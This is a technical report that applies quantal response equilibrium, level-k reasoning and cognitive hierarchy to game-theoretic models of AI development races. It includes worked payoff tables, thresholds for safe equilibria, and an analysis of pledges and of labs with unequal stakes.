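# AI race models solved with quantal response and level-k reasoning instead of Nash equilibrium

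## Race models and three ways to solve them

An AI race model is a mathematical game between developers, who may represent companies or states. Each developer wants to build powerful AI before the others and can go faster by taking less care. Researchers use these models to work out when competition pushes every developer to be careless, and whether a change in the rules would stop it.

A race model specifies what each developer can do and the payoffs from each combination of choices, but the analyst has to add an assumption about how the developers choose. Most published race models assume Nash equilibrium, in which every developer responds perfectly to correct beliefs about its rivals. Behavioural game theory offers two main alternatives. Quantal response equilibrium adds noise to the developers' choices but keeps their beliefs correct. In level-k reasoning, developers still respond perfectly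 to their beliefs, which can be wrong.

### What a race model contains

Every race model has players, some choice about safety, a prize and a risk of disaster. The simplest ones offer only two actions: Safe, which is slower development with precautions, and Unsafe, which is faster development without them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of online participants to play such a race. Each round, Safe moves a company one step forward and Unsafe one and a half, and whoever is ahead at the end collects 100 units of experimental money. A setback can wipe out the winner's entire earnings, with a probability that grows with the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses the same two actions but allows any number of teams. They share a market each round in proportion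 to their speed, and a team that neglects safety may get caught and earn nothing from the market in that round.

In other models, safety is a matter of degree. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known one in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises it, several firms compete once, the firm with the highest score wins, and cutting safety raises a firm's chance of winning. A parameter called enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is for a firm, on a scale where a disaster is the worst case. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and a disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold.

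A developer's incentive to choose Safe depends on who bears the disaster. In the experimental race, the setback ruins only the company that took the risk, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a single disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A selfish developer takes full account of a private risk and will choose Safe if that risk is large enough. When the risk is shared, part of the damage falls on rivals, and a selfish developer ignores that part.

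### Nash equilibrium, and a race with one equilibrium or two

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's choice is best given what the others actually do. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, a set of lectures on how people reason in games, separates this into two assumptions. Players maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs, and their beliefs about each other are true. The second assumption is far stronger.

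Crawford gives two possible reasons why players' beliefs about each other would be correct. Players may have learned from many earlier plays of much the same game, in which case they hardly need to think about each other. Or they may reason their way to the equilibrium without precedent, but this usually takes a long chain of thought about what the other side expects, and few laboratory subjects complete it. A race to build transformative AI has no close precedents, except perhaps the regular competition over model releases, where a developer that misjudges loses some market share rather than the whole prize. The case for Nash equilibrium here therefore depends mostly on reasoning, which Crawford considers a much more fragile justification than learning.

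A small table shows how the methods differ. Its numbers are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic and don't come from a published model. Two developers choose at the same time and face the same table, in which each cell gives the payoff to the developer whose action labels the row.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | T | 2 |

T is what a developer can expect from racing against a careful rival: a prize it will very likely win, marked down for the chance that haste ruins it. Liability or a higher private risk would lower T. (In a full model the same change would usually lower the 2 as well.)

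If both developers choose Unsafe, each gets 2 and would get 0 by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium for any T. If both choose Safe, each gets 4 and would get T by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium only if T is at most 4. With T = 5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its only equilibrium is both Unsafe, even though both developers would prefer to be safe together. With T = 3, both outcomes are equilibria and the game is a Stag Hunt, in which a developer does best by choosing Safe if the other does too.

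There is a third, mixed equilibrium when T = 3. If the rival plays Safe with probability q, Safe earns 4q on average and Unsafe earns 3q + 2(1 − q), which is q + 2. These are equal at q = 2/3, so if both developers play Safe two-thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy. This balance is unlikely to last, but it gives a useful threshold, since Safe has the higher average payoff only when the rival's probability of playing Safe is above two-thirds.

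Modellers disagree about which of these games describes the AI race, or perhaps they have different races in mind. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between two economies as a Prisoner's Dilemma because each cares about its capability relative to the other's, so a side that pauses alone always loses ground. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety-relevant games for language models, also classifies capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas, but it classifies the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, when players are restricted to always Safe or always Unsafe, the number of equilibria depends on the level of private risk.

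When there are two equilibria, Nash equilibrium doesn't predict which one players will reach, so analysts often add a rule for choosing between them. The most important rule for what follows is risk dominance. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a rival who is equally likely to choose either action. With T = 3, Safe earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2 against such a rival and Unsafe earns (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so both-Unsafe is risk-dominant even though both-Safe gives each developer twice the payoff. Both-Safe is risk-dominant only if T is below 2. For any T between 2 and 4, a safe equilibrium exists, but a developer with no idea what its rival will do should race.

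### Quantal response equilibrium: noisy choices, correct beliefs

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, in 1995. A QRE is a set of choice probabilities in which players choose better actions more often but not always, and each player correctly anticipates the others' probabilities. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe it as replacing sharp best responses with smoothed ones.

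The usual version is the logit form. Write U(a) for the expected payoff of action a, given the probabilities with which the others really choose. Then a player chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp(λ·U(a)) / [sum of exp(λ·U(b)) over all available actions b].

The precision parameter λ sets how strongly choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0, every exponential equals 1 and the player picks at random. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the better action approaches 1, and the player becomes an exact best responder. In between, the player often makes a slightly worse choice but rarely a much worse one.

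For the race with T = 3, let p be the probability of Safe, the same for both developers. Safe earns 4p, Unsafe earns p + 2, and the difference is 3p − 2. The formula reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(3p − 2))).

Here p appears on both sides, which gives a fixed-point condition: the probability of Safe that a developer expects from its rival must equal the probability that it plays Safe itself. With λ = 1, p = 0.196 satisfies this. Safe then earns 0.78 and Unsafe 2.20, a difference of −1.41, and the right-hand side gives 0.196 again. With T = 5 the payoff difference is p − 2, and the same procedure gives 0.134. The table below lists the probability of Safe in every symmetric QRE at five levels of precision.

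| λ | T = 5 (one Nash equilibrium) | T = 3 (two, plus the mixed one) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 13% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.03%, 76.5% or 97.6% |

When T = 5, the only effect of noise is that players sometimes choose safety by accident. When T = 3, noise prevents any QRE from corresponding to the safe equilibrium until λ reaches about 3.1.

To see why, suppose that at λ = 1 each developer begins by expecting the other to be Safe for certain. Safe is then better by 1, and the formula has each of them choosing it 73% of the time. That is barely above the two-thirds mark, and the noisy response to it is 55%, which is below the mark. The response to 55% is 41%, then 32%, and the sequence settles at 20%. Simply adding random errors to the safe equilibrium, a cruder method that Crawford calls "equilibrium plus noise", would give 73%, because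 only in a QRE do the players also respond to each other's noise.

At high precision the T = 3 race again has several QREs, so we need a way to choose between them. A common method is to follow the principal branch, the path of QREs traced continuously from random choice at λ = 0 as precision rises, and select the equilibrium where it ends. In the right-hand column of the table the branch runs 50%, 40%, 20%, 2%, 0.03%, and so ends at both-Unsafe, which is also the risk-dominant equilibrium. The other two solutions lie on a separate piece of the curve and tend to both-Safe and to the two-thirds mixture as λ grows without limit.

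The value of λ depends on the units used for payoffs, because the formula multiplies the two together. If every payoff in a model is multiplied by 100, λ must be 100 times smaller to describe the same behaviour. This change of scale does not affect the predictions of Nash equilibrium or level-k reasoning. Values of λ from different race models can therefore be compared only when their payoffs are in common units.

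The noise need not mean that AI developers are irrational. Suppose each developer's payoff from each action has a private part that neither the rival nor the analyst can see, such as a nervous board or an unpublished test result. Each developer knows its own private part and always picks the better action, but its choice looks random from outside. If the difference between the private parts for the two actions follows a logistic distribution with scale 1/λ, the probability of each choice is exactly the logit formula, and the QRE is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game with private information. At λ = 1 this hidden difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8, in a table whose visible payoffs run from 0 to 4 or 5. Low precision under this reading therefore means that developers have large private reasons that the model leaves out. The reading also requires the private parts to be independent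 across developers. News that alarms every laboratory at once, such as a shared discovery about a hazard, would move all their choices together, and the standard formula does not allow for this.

Crawford has two objections to QRE that bear on races. First, if we reject Nash equilibrium because its reasoning is too hard for people, QRE is worse, because players must find a fixed point among whole probability distributions. Second, a developer has to know how noisy its rivals are, which is an odd assumption about someone who supposedly cannot work out the Nash equilibrium. The private-shock reading weakens the first objection, since no one is making mistakes, but the developer still needs to know how large its rivals' private shocks tend to be. Estimating λ from data is also a problem, because Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*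 that without further assumptions QRE can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game.

### Level-k reasoning: exact choices, wrong beliefs

Level-k reasoning came out of experiments in which people held incorrect beliefs about each other. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published early versions in 1994 and 1995, and Rosemarie Nagel ran the most famous experiment in 1995. In groups of 15 to 18, each person guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to some fraction of the group's average, such as two-thirds, won a prize. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, but according to Crawford, none of Nagel's subjects did so at first. Their guesses bunched near 33 and 22. When the fraction is two-thirds, the best guess is about 33 if everyone else guesses at random, because their average would be about 50, and 22 if everyone else guesses 33.

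The model formalizes that pattern by assuming that a level-k player best responds to the belief that all others are level k−1. All higher levels are computed from the level-0 anchor, which is the assumed behaviour of a non-strategic player. In most applications, level-0 players choose at random with equal probabilities. These players may exist only in the beliefs of level-1 players, and Crawford's review of the estimates reports mainly levels 1, 2 and 3 in the data.

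In the race with T = 3 and a random anchor, a level-1 developer expects its rival to play Safe half the time. Its expected payoff is 2 from Safe and 2.5 from Unsafe, so it races. Risk dominance uses the same calculation. A level-2 developer expects a level-1 rival to race, in which case Safe earns 0 and Unsafe earns 2, so it races too, as does every higher level.

If the anchor, level 0, is instead a developer that always keeps its public safety promises, level 1 compares a payoff of 4 for Safe with 3 for Unsafe and chooses Safe. Level 2 expects Safe and also chooses Safe, as does every higher level. The levels above 0 switch from Unsafe to Safe once the anchor chooses Safe more than two-thirds of the time. Level-k reasoning therefore gives one answer where Nash equilibrium gives two, but in this game that answer depends entirely on the anchor, so the argument about which equilibrium to expect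 becomes an argument about how a naive developer behaves. With T = 5 the anchor doesn't matter, because Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and every level from 1 up chooses it.

Two level-1 developers each wrongly think the other is tossing a coin, but in the games so far they still reach an equilibrium. False beliefs do more visible harm if mutual racing is a catastrophe. If T stays at 5 and the 2 in the bottom right corner becomes −2, the game is Chicken, in which each side wants to race only if the other plays Safe. A level-1 developer expects 2 from Safe and (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 from racing, so it plays Safe. A level-2 developer expects its rival to play Safe, so it races, and a level-3 developer expects its rival to race, so it plays Safe. If two level-2 developers meet, both race because each is certain that the other will play Safe, and both get −2. Mutual racing is not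 a pure Nash equilibrium of this game, because either developer would do better by switching to Safe.

Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy in 2004. It is a variant of level-k in which each player best responds to a mixture of all lower levels. As Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, explains, the players get the relative numbers of the lower levels right and go wrong only in ignoring anyone at their own level or above. The levels usually follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so that the share of players at level h is

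f(h) = e^(−τ) · τ^h / h!

and a level-k player gives each lower level h the weight f(h) divided by the sum of f over levels 0 to k − 1. Crawford reports that estimates of τ are often close to 1.5. At that value about 22% of players are level 0, which he thinks is far too many.

With τ = 1.5, T = 3 and a random anchor, level-1 players race as before. Level-2 players believe the population is 40% level 0 and 60% level 1, so they expect a rival to choose Safe 20% of the time. Safe would then earn 0.8 and Unsafe 2.2, so they race too. Players at higher levels expect Safe even less often and also race. Only level-0 players choose Safe, which they do half the time by chance, so the predicted rate of Safe is 11%.

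The next table sets the methods side by side for the original race, with 2 in the bottom right corner.

| Method | Choice, given beliefs | Beliefs about the rival | Safe rate, T = 5 | Safe rate, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | exact | correct | 0% | 0%, 67% or 100% |
| Logit QRE, λ = 1 | noisy | correct | 13% | 20% |
| Level-k (k ≥ 1), random anchor | exact | rival is one level lower | 0% | 0% |
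| Level-k (k ≥ 1), Safe anchor | exact | rival is one level lower | 0% | 100% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5, random anchor | exact above level 0 | rival is from some lower level | 11% | 11% |

A QRE with λ of about 1.25 would also predict 11% Safe when T = 3, so researchers could not tell from a single observed rate whether noise or shallow reasoning produced it.

Players who can reason deeply may also act at a low level. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024) shows that players with no limit on their depth of reasoning will behave as the cognitive hierarchy predicts, provided they all take it for granted that a level-k player faces only lower levels. A level-k player then stops after at most k steps because further steps would change nothing. In an AI race, even a laboratory staffed by game theorists would act like a level-1 player if it was convinced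 that its rival was not thinking strategically.

### What has been applied to AI races so far

Five searches in October 2026, three of a preprint archive and two of the wider web, found no paper that solves an AI race model with quantal response equilibrium, level-k reasoning or the cognitive hierarchy. These searches were limited and could have missed a thesis or an obscure working paper. The papers they did find use only equilibrium or evolutionary methods. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has a Nash solution under two of its three assumptions about what firms know, and a Bayesian Nash solution, the counterpart for private information, under the third. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses game theory to look for equilibria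 between the United States and China.

Fernández Domingos and Han come closest, since they fit a noisy model to people's choices in an AI race, but the noise is of a different kind. In their evolutionary model, players copy one another, and the chance that one player adopts another's strategy rises with the gap in payoffs along the same S-shaped curve as the logit formula. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random. The model's estimated strength of selection is not a λ, because no player forms a belief about a rival, correct or not.

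Outside AI, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) applied quantal response to a race in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*. Their laboratory subjects competed in R&D for repeated prizes over an indefinite number of rounds. Standard theory's predictions changed sharply with small changes in the parameters, but the subjects' behaviour changed far less. The working-paper version, *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (2008), reports that subjects invested most when the rivals were close together, and that a quantal response model could explain this largely without assuming that people enjoy beating each other. This is an encouraging precedent for modelling races this way, though ordinary R&D races lack the disaster that separates the safe equilibrium from the unsafe one in most AI models.

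Researchers have also applied both ideas to other safety problems. *EvoQRE* (2026) uses logit QRE to simulate road traffic, and *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) uses the cognitive hierarchy to describe a defender facing an automated cyber attacker.

The sections below therefore re-solve published race models using the payoffs in the original papers. The results are this report's own and no journal has reviewed them, so the steps appear in full.

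## A two-lab race with a safe and an unsafe equilibrium

The race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is a good first case because, with one simplification, it reduces to four numbers. Each round, two Safe companies earn 1 point each and two Unsafe ones earn 2 each. If one is Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. If the two companies finish level, they share the winner's prize of 100.

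The simplification is that each lab picks one policy, Safe or Unsafe, and keeps to it for the whole race. Let p be the maximum private risk, which is the probability that a winner who was always Unsafe suffers a setback and loses everything. (In the earlier example p was the probability of Safe play. From here on q has that meaning.) Each lab's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
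|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe** | (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = (1 − p) × 121.6 | (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − p) × 68 |

Fernández Domingos and Han derive the Nash equilibria of this table. Both-Safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least (1 − p) × 121.6, which needs p of at least 1 − 59/121.6 = 0.515. Both-Unsafe is an equilibrium if (1 − p) × 68 is at least 5.4, which needs p of at most 1 − 5.4/68 = 0.921. Below 0.515 the only equilibrium is both-Unsafe, and above 0.921 the only one is both-Safe. Between those values both exist, along with a mixed equilibrium. Two Unsafe labs earn more than two Safe ones if p is below 0.132, which includes p = 0.1, one of the three risk levels in the experiment. At that level, racing could be worse only for people outside the labs, whom the model leaves out.

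The equilibria change if labs don't have to commit in advance to always Safe or always Unsafe. A lab that plays Unsafe once and then copies its rival finishes half a step ahead of an always-Safe lab and takes the whole prize at very little risk. In a nine-round race with p = 0.6, its expected payoff is (1 − 0.6/9) × 110.4, or about 103 points, against 59 for staying Safe. When Fernández Domingos and Han allow such conditional strategies, always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of their three risk levels. At p = 0.6 only unsafe equilibria remain, and at p = 0.9 the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy the rival. The two-policy game therefore suits labs that commit to a way of working and can't make small changes midway, and it probably makes safety look easier than it is.

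The quantal response and level-k solutions below are new calculations from these four payoffs.

### One switching point instead of two

Suppose a lab believes that its rival is Safe with probability q. Safe then earns 5.4 + 53.6q, and Unsafe earns (1 − p)(68 + 53.6q). The number 53.6 appears twice because a rival's switch from Unsafe to Safe is worth 53.6 points to a lab, before any setback, whatever the lab itself does. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

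advantage of Safe = 53.6pq + 68p − 62.6.

This is zero when q equals

q* = (62.6 − 68p) / (53.6p),

which is how confident a lab must be in its rival before Safe becomes the better choice. At p = 0.515, q* is 1, so a lab needs complete confidence. At p = 0.921 it is 0, and a lab needs none. These are the two Nash bounds again.

A level-1 lab with a uniform anchor believes that q is one half. Its advantage from Safe is 94.8p − 62.6, which is positive only when p is above 0.660. Both-Safe becomes risk-dominant at the same threshold. Higher levels choose the same action as level 1, as in the T = 3 race, because that action is the best reply to itself.

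The endpoint of the logit QRE's principal branch also switches from both-Unsafe to both-Safe at p = 0.660. In a logit QRE, a lab plays Safe more than half the time only if Safe has the higher expected payoff. When p is between 0.515 and 0.660, Safe has the higher payoff only if the rival plays it with probability above q*, which is more than one half. So no QRE can have a value of q between 50% and q*. The branch starts at 50% and moves down as soon as λ rises above zero, because Safe does worse against a rival who plays each action half the time. It can't cross the gap at any λ, so it ends at both-Unsafe. Above 0.660, the reverse argument shows that the branch ends at both-Safe. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, gives the general result that in symmetric two-action games with two pure equilibria, the branch always leads to the risk-dominant one.

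The next table covers the range where both outcomes of the race are Nash equilibria. Its last column gives the precision below which only one QRE exists.

| Maximum risk p | Confidence needed (q*) | Level 1 and above (uniform anchor), and end of principal branch | The other outcome has a QRE only if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 85% | Unsafe | 1.02 |
| 0.60 | 68% | Unsafe | 0.31 |
| 0.65 | 53% | Unsafe | 0.14 |
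| 0.70 | 40% | Safe | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 19% | Safe | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 3% | Safe | 4.6 |

Suppose a regulator can raise p, for instance through liability. Under Nash equilibrium, safety becomes possible at a risk of 0.52 and certain at 0.93, but between those values the theory doesn't determine which outcome occurs. Level-k reasoning with a uniform anchor and the principal branch of quantal response equilibrium both place the entire switch to safety at 0.660. That threshold is about 15 percentage points higher than an optimist would infer from the Nash analysis, and 26 points lower than a pessimist would.

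Noise removes unsafe equilibria as well as safe ones. At p = 0.9, both-Unsafe is still a Nash equilibrium, but a lab will race only if it is at least 97% sure that its rival is racing too, and even a little noise rules out that much certainty. The unsafe QRE exists only when λ is at least about 4.6, which is about fifteen times the threshold for the safe QRE at p = 0.6.

### How precise the labs must be

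At p = 0.6, Safe earns 59 against a Safe rival and 5.4 against an Unsafe one, while Unsafe earns 48.64 and 27.2. The QRE condition is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(32.16q − 21.8))),

with λ measured per payoff point. There is no need to look for a QRE in which the two labs behave differently. Each lab's probability of Safe rises with the other's, so if lab A were Safe more often than lab B, B would have to be Safe more often than A.

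The following table gives the probability of Safe in every QRE at the three risk levels from the experiment.

| λ | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 25% | 47% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 38% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 16% | 99% |
| 0.2 | under 0.01% | 1.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | under 0.01% | 0.02%, 77% or 98% | over 99.9% |

On the principal branch at p = 0.6, a lab is Unsafe about 62% of the time at λ = 0.05 and 84% of the time at λ = 0.1. Putting q = 0.384 back into the formula at λ = 0.05 confirms the first share, since the exponent is 0.05 × (21.8 − 12.35) = 0.47 and 1/(1 + e^0.47) is 0.384 again. Because the noise is independent across labs, both labs are Safe in only about 15% of races at λ = 0.05.

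To find where the mostly-Safe solutions begin, rearrange the condition to give λ for each q:

λ = ln(q/(1 − q)) / (32.16q − 21.8).

When q is just above 0.678, the denominator is close to zero, so λ is very large. As q rises, λ falls to a minimum of 0.306 at q = 0.885, then rises again as q approaches 1. A QRE with mostly Safe play therefore exists only when λ is at least 0.306, and above that value there are two. As λ increases, one moves towards 100% Safe and the other towards the mixed Nash equilibrium at 67.8% Safe.

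A lab choosing between two actions whose expected payoffs differ by 10 points picks the better one 96% of the time at λ = 0.306, 73% at λ = 0.1, and 62% at λ = 0.05. The safe outcome thus depends on labs rarely making a 10-point mistake and expecting their rivals to rarely make one too.

Higher precision makes the prediction less definite because each lab reacts more sharply to the other. On a plot of one lab's probability of Safe against its rival's, every point where the curve meets the diagonal is a QRE. The curve's slope is never more than 32.16λ/4, so when λ is below 0.124 the slope is less than 1 everywhere and the curve can meet the diagonal only once. As λ rises, the curve steepens around q*, and above 0.306 it meets the diagonal three times. In the limit it becomes a step from 0 to 1 at q*, which is the exact best response, and the three meeting points are the three Nash equilibria.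 Adding noise therefore doesn't guarantee a unique prediction unless λ is low or the analyst follows the principal branch and discards the other solutions.

Following the branch assumes that the labs begin by choosing at random and become more precise together. Zhang justifies this by learning, since estimates of λ usually rise as experimental subjects repeat a game. That is a weak justification for a race that happens once. The assumption would also be wrong for labs that started from a shared habit of caution. Suppose they are already at the safe QRE with λ = 0.4, where each chooses Safe 98% of the time, and their decisions then become noisier, perhaps because of staff turnover or worse information about each other's plans. If they move smoothly from one QRE to the next, the Safe share falls to about 88% as λ drops to 0.306. Below that value, the only remaining QRE has them choosing Safe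 about 0.1% of the time. Becoming more precise again would not restore safety, because the unsafe QRE exists at every λ. When λ is above 0.306, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends on the labs' history.

At p = 0.1 the selection problem disappears, since Unsafe is better by at least 50 points whatever the rival does. The methods differ here in how much Safe play they predict. Under quantal response with λ = 0.05, a lab still plays Safe about 6% of the time, whereas labs at level 1 and above never do. The cognitive hierarchy with a mean of 1.5 levels again gives 11%. Participants in the experiment chose Safe in about 36% of decisions at this risk. Accidental Safe play should not count as a safety benefit, because both labs play Safe together in fewer than 1 in 250 races at λ = 0.05.

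### What counts as a random lab

The level-k results so far assume that a level-0 lab tosses a coin once to choose its policy and then keeps it. It would be equally natural to read "random" as a new coin toss every round, and a level-1 lab would then face a very different rival.

An always-Safe lab loses to a rival that plays Unsafe even once, and a rival that randomises every round almost always does so over five or more rounds. Safe therefore earns only 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 points of income plus about half a point from the rare ties. An always-Unsafe lab almost always wins and earns about (1 − p) × 119.3. If labs can choose only between always-Safe and always-Unsafe, level 1 prefers Unsafe until p reaches about 0.935. Level 2 and above expect an Unsafe rival and play Unsafe up to p = 0.921. So at p = 0.9, all levels above 0 play Safe if the naive lab randomises once and Unsafe if it randomises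 every round. An analyst can't determine from the payoffs which naive lab to assume.

The list of available actions has a similar effect, and it affects quantal response as much as level-k. Suppose that at p = 0.6 the analyst splits Safe into three policies with identical payoffs, such as three forms of external testing. A uniform anchor now plays Safe with probability 3/4, which is above the required 67.8%, so every higher level plays Safe. The principal branch also starts at 3/4 and ends at both-Safe. With only two versions of Safe, the starting point is 2/3 and both methods still end at Unsafe. Zhang proves a stronger result for quantal response, that adding one suitably chosen action no sensible player would take can make the branch end at any strict equilibrium of a symmetric game. The predictions for this race therefore depend on whether it is justified to treat Safe and Unsafe as two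 comparable options.

### Pledges and the level-0 anchor

As in the T = 3 race, changing the level-0 anchor can reverse the result. At p = 0.6, every higher level plays Safe if a level-0 lab plays Safe with probability above 0.678. A public promise, for example, could raise the naive expectation that a lab will play Safe from 50% to 70%.

Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, study this kind of promise, a message that states what the sender intends to do and has no direct effect on payoffs. Their level-0 players choose an action at random and ignore the messages they receive. These players don't understand the game well enough to gain from lying, and Ellingsen and Östling assume that players tell the truth when they can't gain from a lie. A level-1 player therefore believes the messages.

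In the race at p = 0.6, with one lab speaking and the other listening, the steps are as follows:

- A level-1 speaker thinks the listener will ignore the message. It still faces a coin-toss, so it announces Unsafe and means it.
- A level-1 listener believes the message and copies it. A "Safe" pledge makes it Safe.
- A level-2 speaker expects to be believed. If it pledges Safe and keeps the pledge, it earns 59. Breaking the pledge would earn 48.64, and announcing Unsafe would earn 27.2, so it pledges Safe and keeps its word.
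- A level-2 listener expects a level-1 speaker to announce Unsafe. If it hears "Safe" instead, it concludes that the speaker must be level 0, and therefore truthful, and plays Safe.

The labs reach the safe equilibrium when each uses two steps of reasoning, even though Unsafe is risk-dominant. Ellingsen and Östling prove this for all games of this type, whether one side speaks or both do. They also find that average payoffs may be higher when both speak.

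Robert Aumann's well-known objection is that a promise of caution carries no information, because a player who intends to race also wants its rival to be careful. In this race an Unsafe lab earns 48.64 against a Safe rival and 27.2 against an Unsafe one, so it gains if its rival believes the promise. In the level-k model, however, what matters is whether the speaker would keep its promise once believed, and at p = 0.6 it would. Ellingsen and Östling cite two earlier experiments on such games. Gary Charness found that one-way messages brought substantial coordination on the better equilibrium. Russell Cooper and colleagues found that one-way messages helped and two-way messages helped more.

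A partly credible pledge can work. If a listener believes the pledge is binding with probability c, and otherwise thinks the speaker is equally likely to choose Safe or race, it expects Safe with probability (1 + c)/2. This exceeds the required 0.678 when c is above 0.36. If the listener instead expects an unbound lab to race for certain, c must be above 0.678. At p = 0.55, these thresholds for c rise to 0.71 and 0.85. When p is below 0.515, no pledge has any effect, because the listener would race even against a lab it trusted completely.

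When the labs are identical, a pledge is worth believing in the same range of p in which it is worth keeping. This probably doesn't hold for real labs. Suppose lab A's maximum risk is 0.4 and lab B's stays at 0.6. A now prefers Unsafe whatever B does, but it earns 73 points if B plays Safe and 41 if B plays Unsafe. A level-2 A therefore pledges Safe and then plays Unsafe. A level-1 or level-2 B believes the pledge and earns 5.4 points, when playing Unsafe would have earned it 27.2. A level-3 B doesn't believe it. Wengström's *Price competition, level-k theory and communication* (2008) reports similar behaviour in a pricing experiment, where people seemed to lie to players they thought were reasoning less deeply than themselves. The level-k model's success in that experiment depended on players sharing a view of how level 0 behaves, and labs from different countries may well not share one.

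Other evidence is also mixed. Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström, in *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, tested one-way messages in eight games. Players used the messages both to coordinate and to deceive, and the messages shifted beliefs even in games players could have solved by ruling out bad actions. Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy together explained many of the patterns but not all. Crawford's *Let's Talk It Over* (2017) applies level-k reasoning to conversations in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. His conclusions about how well talk works differ considerably from those of earlier equilibrium-style analyses, and he suggests that the players' "agreements" are not a full meeting of minds.

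### Labs with unequal stakes

For identical labs, the principal branch and risk dominance always select the same equilibrium. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) shows that they can select different equilibria when the labs are unequal, contrary to a claim Theodore Turocy published in 2005. Zhang's thesis contains a full proof.

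Their result is easiest to state in terms of what each lab would lose by leaving an equilibrium on its own. For unequal players, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two losses is larger. The principal branch also depends on their sum. If the same equilibrium has both the larger product and the larger sum, the branch ends there. If they point to different equilibria, the outcome depends on the details, and a good approximation is to compare the sums of the square roots of the losses. (That rule is exact for one particular form of noise, and Zhang finds that the logit form comes very close to it.)

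Suppose lab A has a maximum risk of 0.61 and lab B has a maximum risk of 0.75. Lab B's payoffs are all one-fifth of those in the table, as they might be for a small company with less to win.

| | Both Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A's loss from switching alone | 11.58 | 21.12 |
| B's loss from switching alone | 5.72 | 2.32 |
| Product | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| Sum | 17.3 | 23.4 |
| Sum of square roots | 5.79 | 6.12 |

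Both-Safe is risk-dominant, but both-Unsafe has the larger sum and the larger sum of square roots. Solving the two logit conditions together confirms that the principal branch goes to Unsafe. At λ = 0.1, lab A plays Safe 40% of the time and lab B 52%. These rates fall to 27% and 49% at λ = 0.2, 6% and 37% at 0.3, and 0.9% and 29% at 0.4. No other QRE exists up to λ = 0.3, so these values must lie on the principal branch.

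B has little at stake, so its choices stay close to 50–50 for a long time as λ rises. A favours Safe only if it is at least 65% sure that B will choose Safe, so it moves to Unsafe while B is still near 50%. B would have favoured Safe against an undecided rival, but it eventually follows A to Unsafe. Shrinking one lab's payoffs does not change its best responses or risk dominance, but at a common λ it makes that lab noisier and therefore harder to coordinate with. The same thing would happen if B had equal stakes and one-fifth of A's precision. For the branch to end at both-Safe, A's maximum risk has to reach about 0.62, whereas 0.59 is enough for risk dominance.

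The two criteria give fairly similar thresholds in this example, but the gap is larger in Zhang's own logit example. In that example, one player's stakes are a quarter of the other's, and the low-stakes player needs only 30% confidence in its partner. Risk dominance favours coordination on the first action as long as the high-stakes player needs less than 70% confidence, but the principal branch leads to that outcome only if the high-stakes player needs less than about 60%. If one player's stakes are negligible, the other player's preferences alone determine where the branch ends. A large lab's exposure to risk would therefore matter much more than a small one's, even though both have the same power to start a race.

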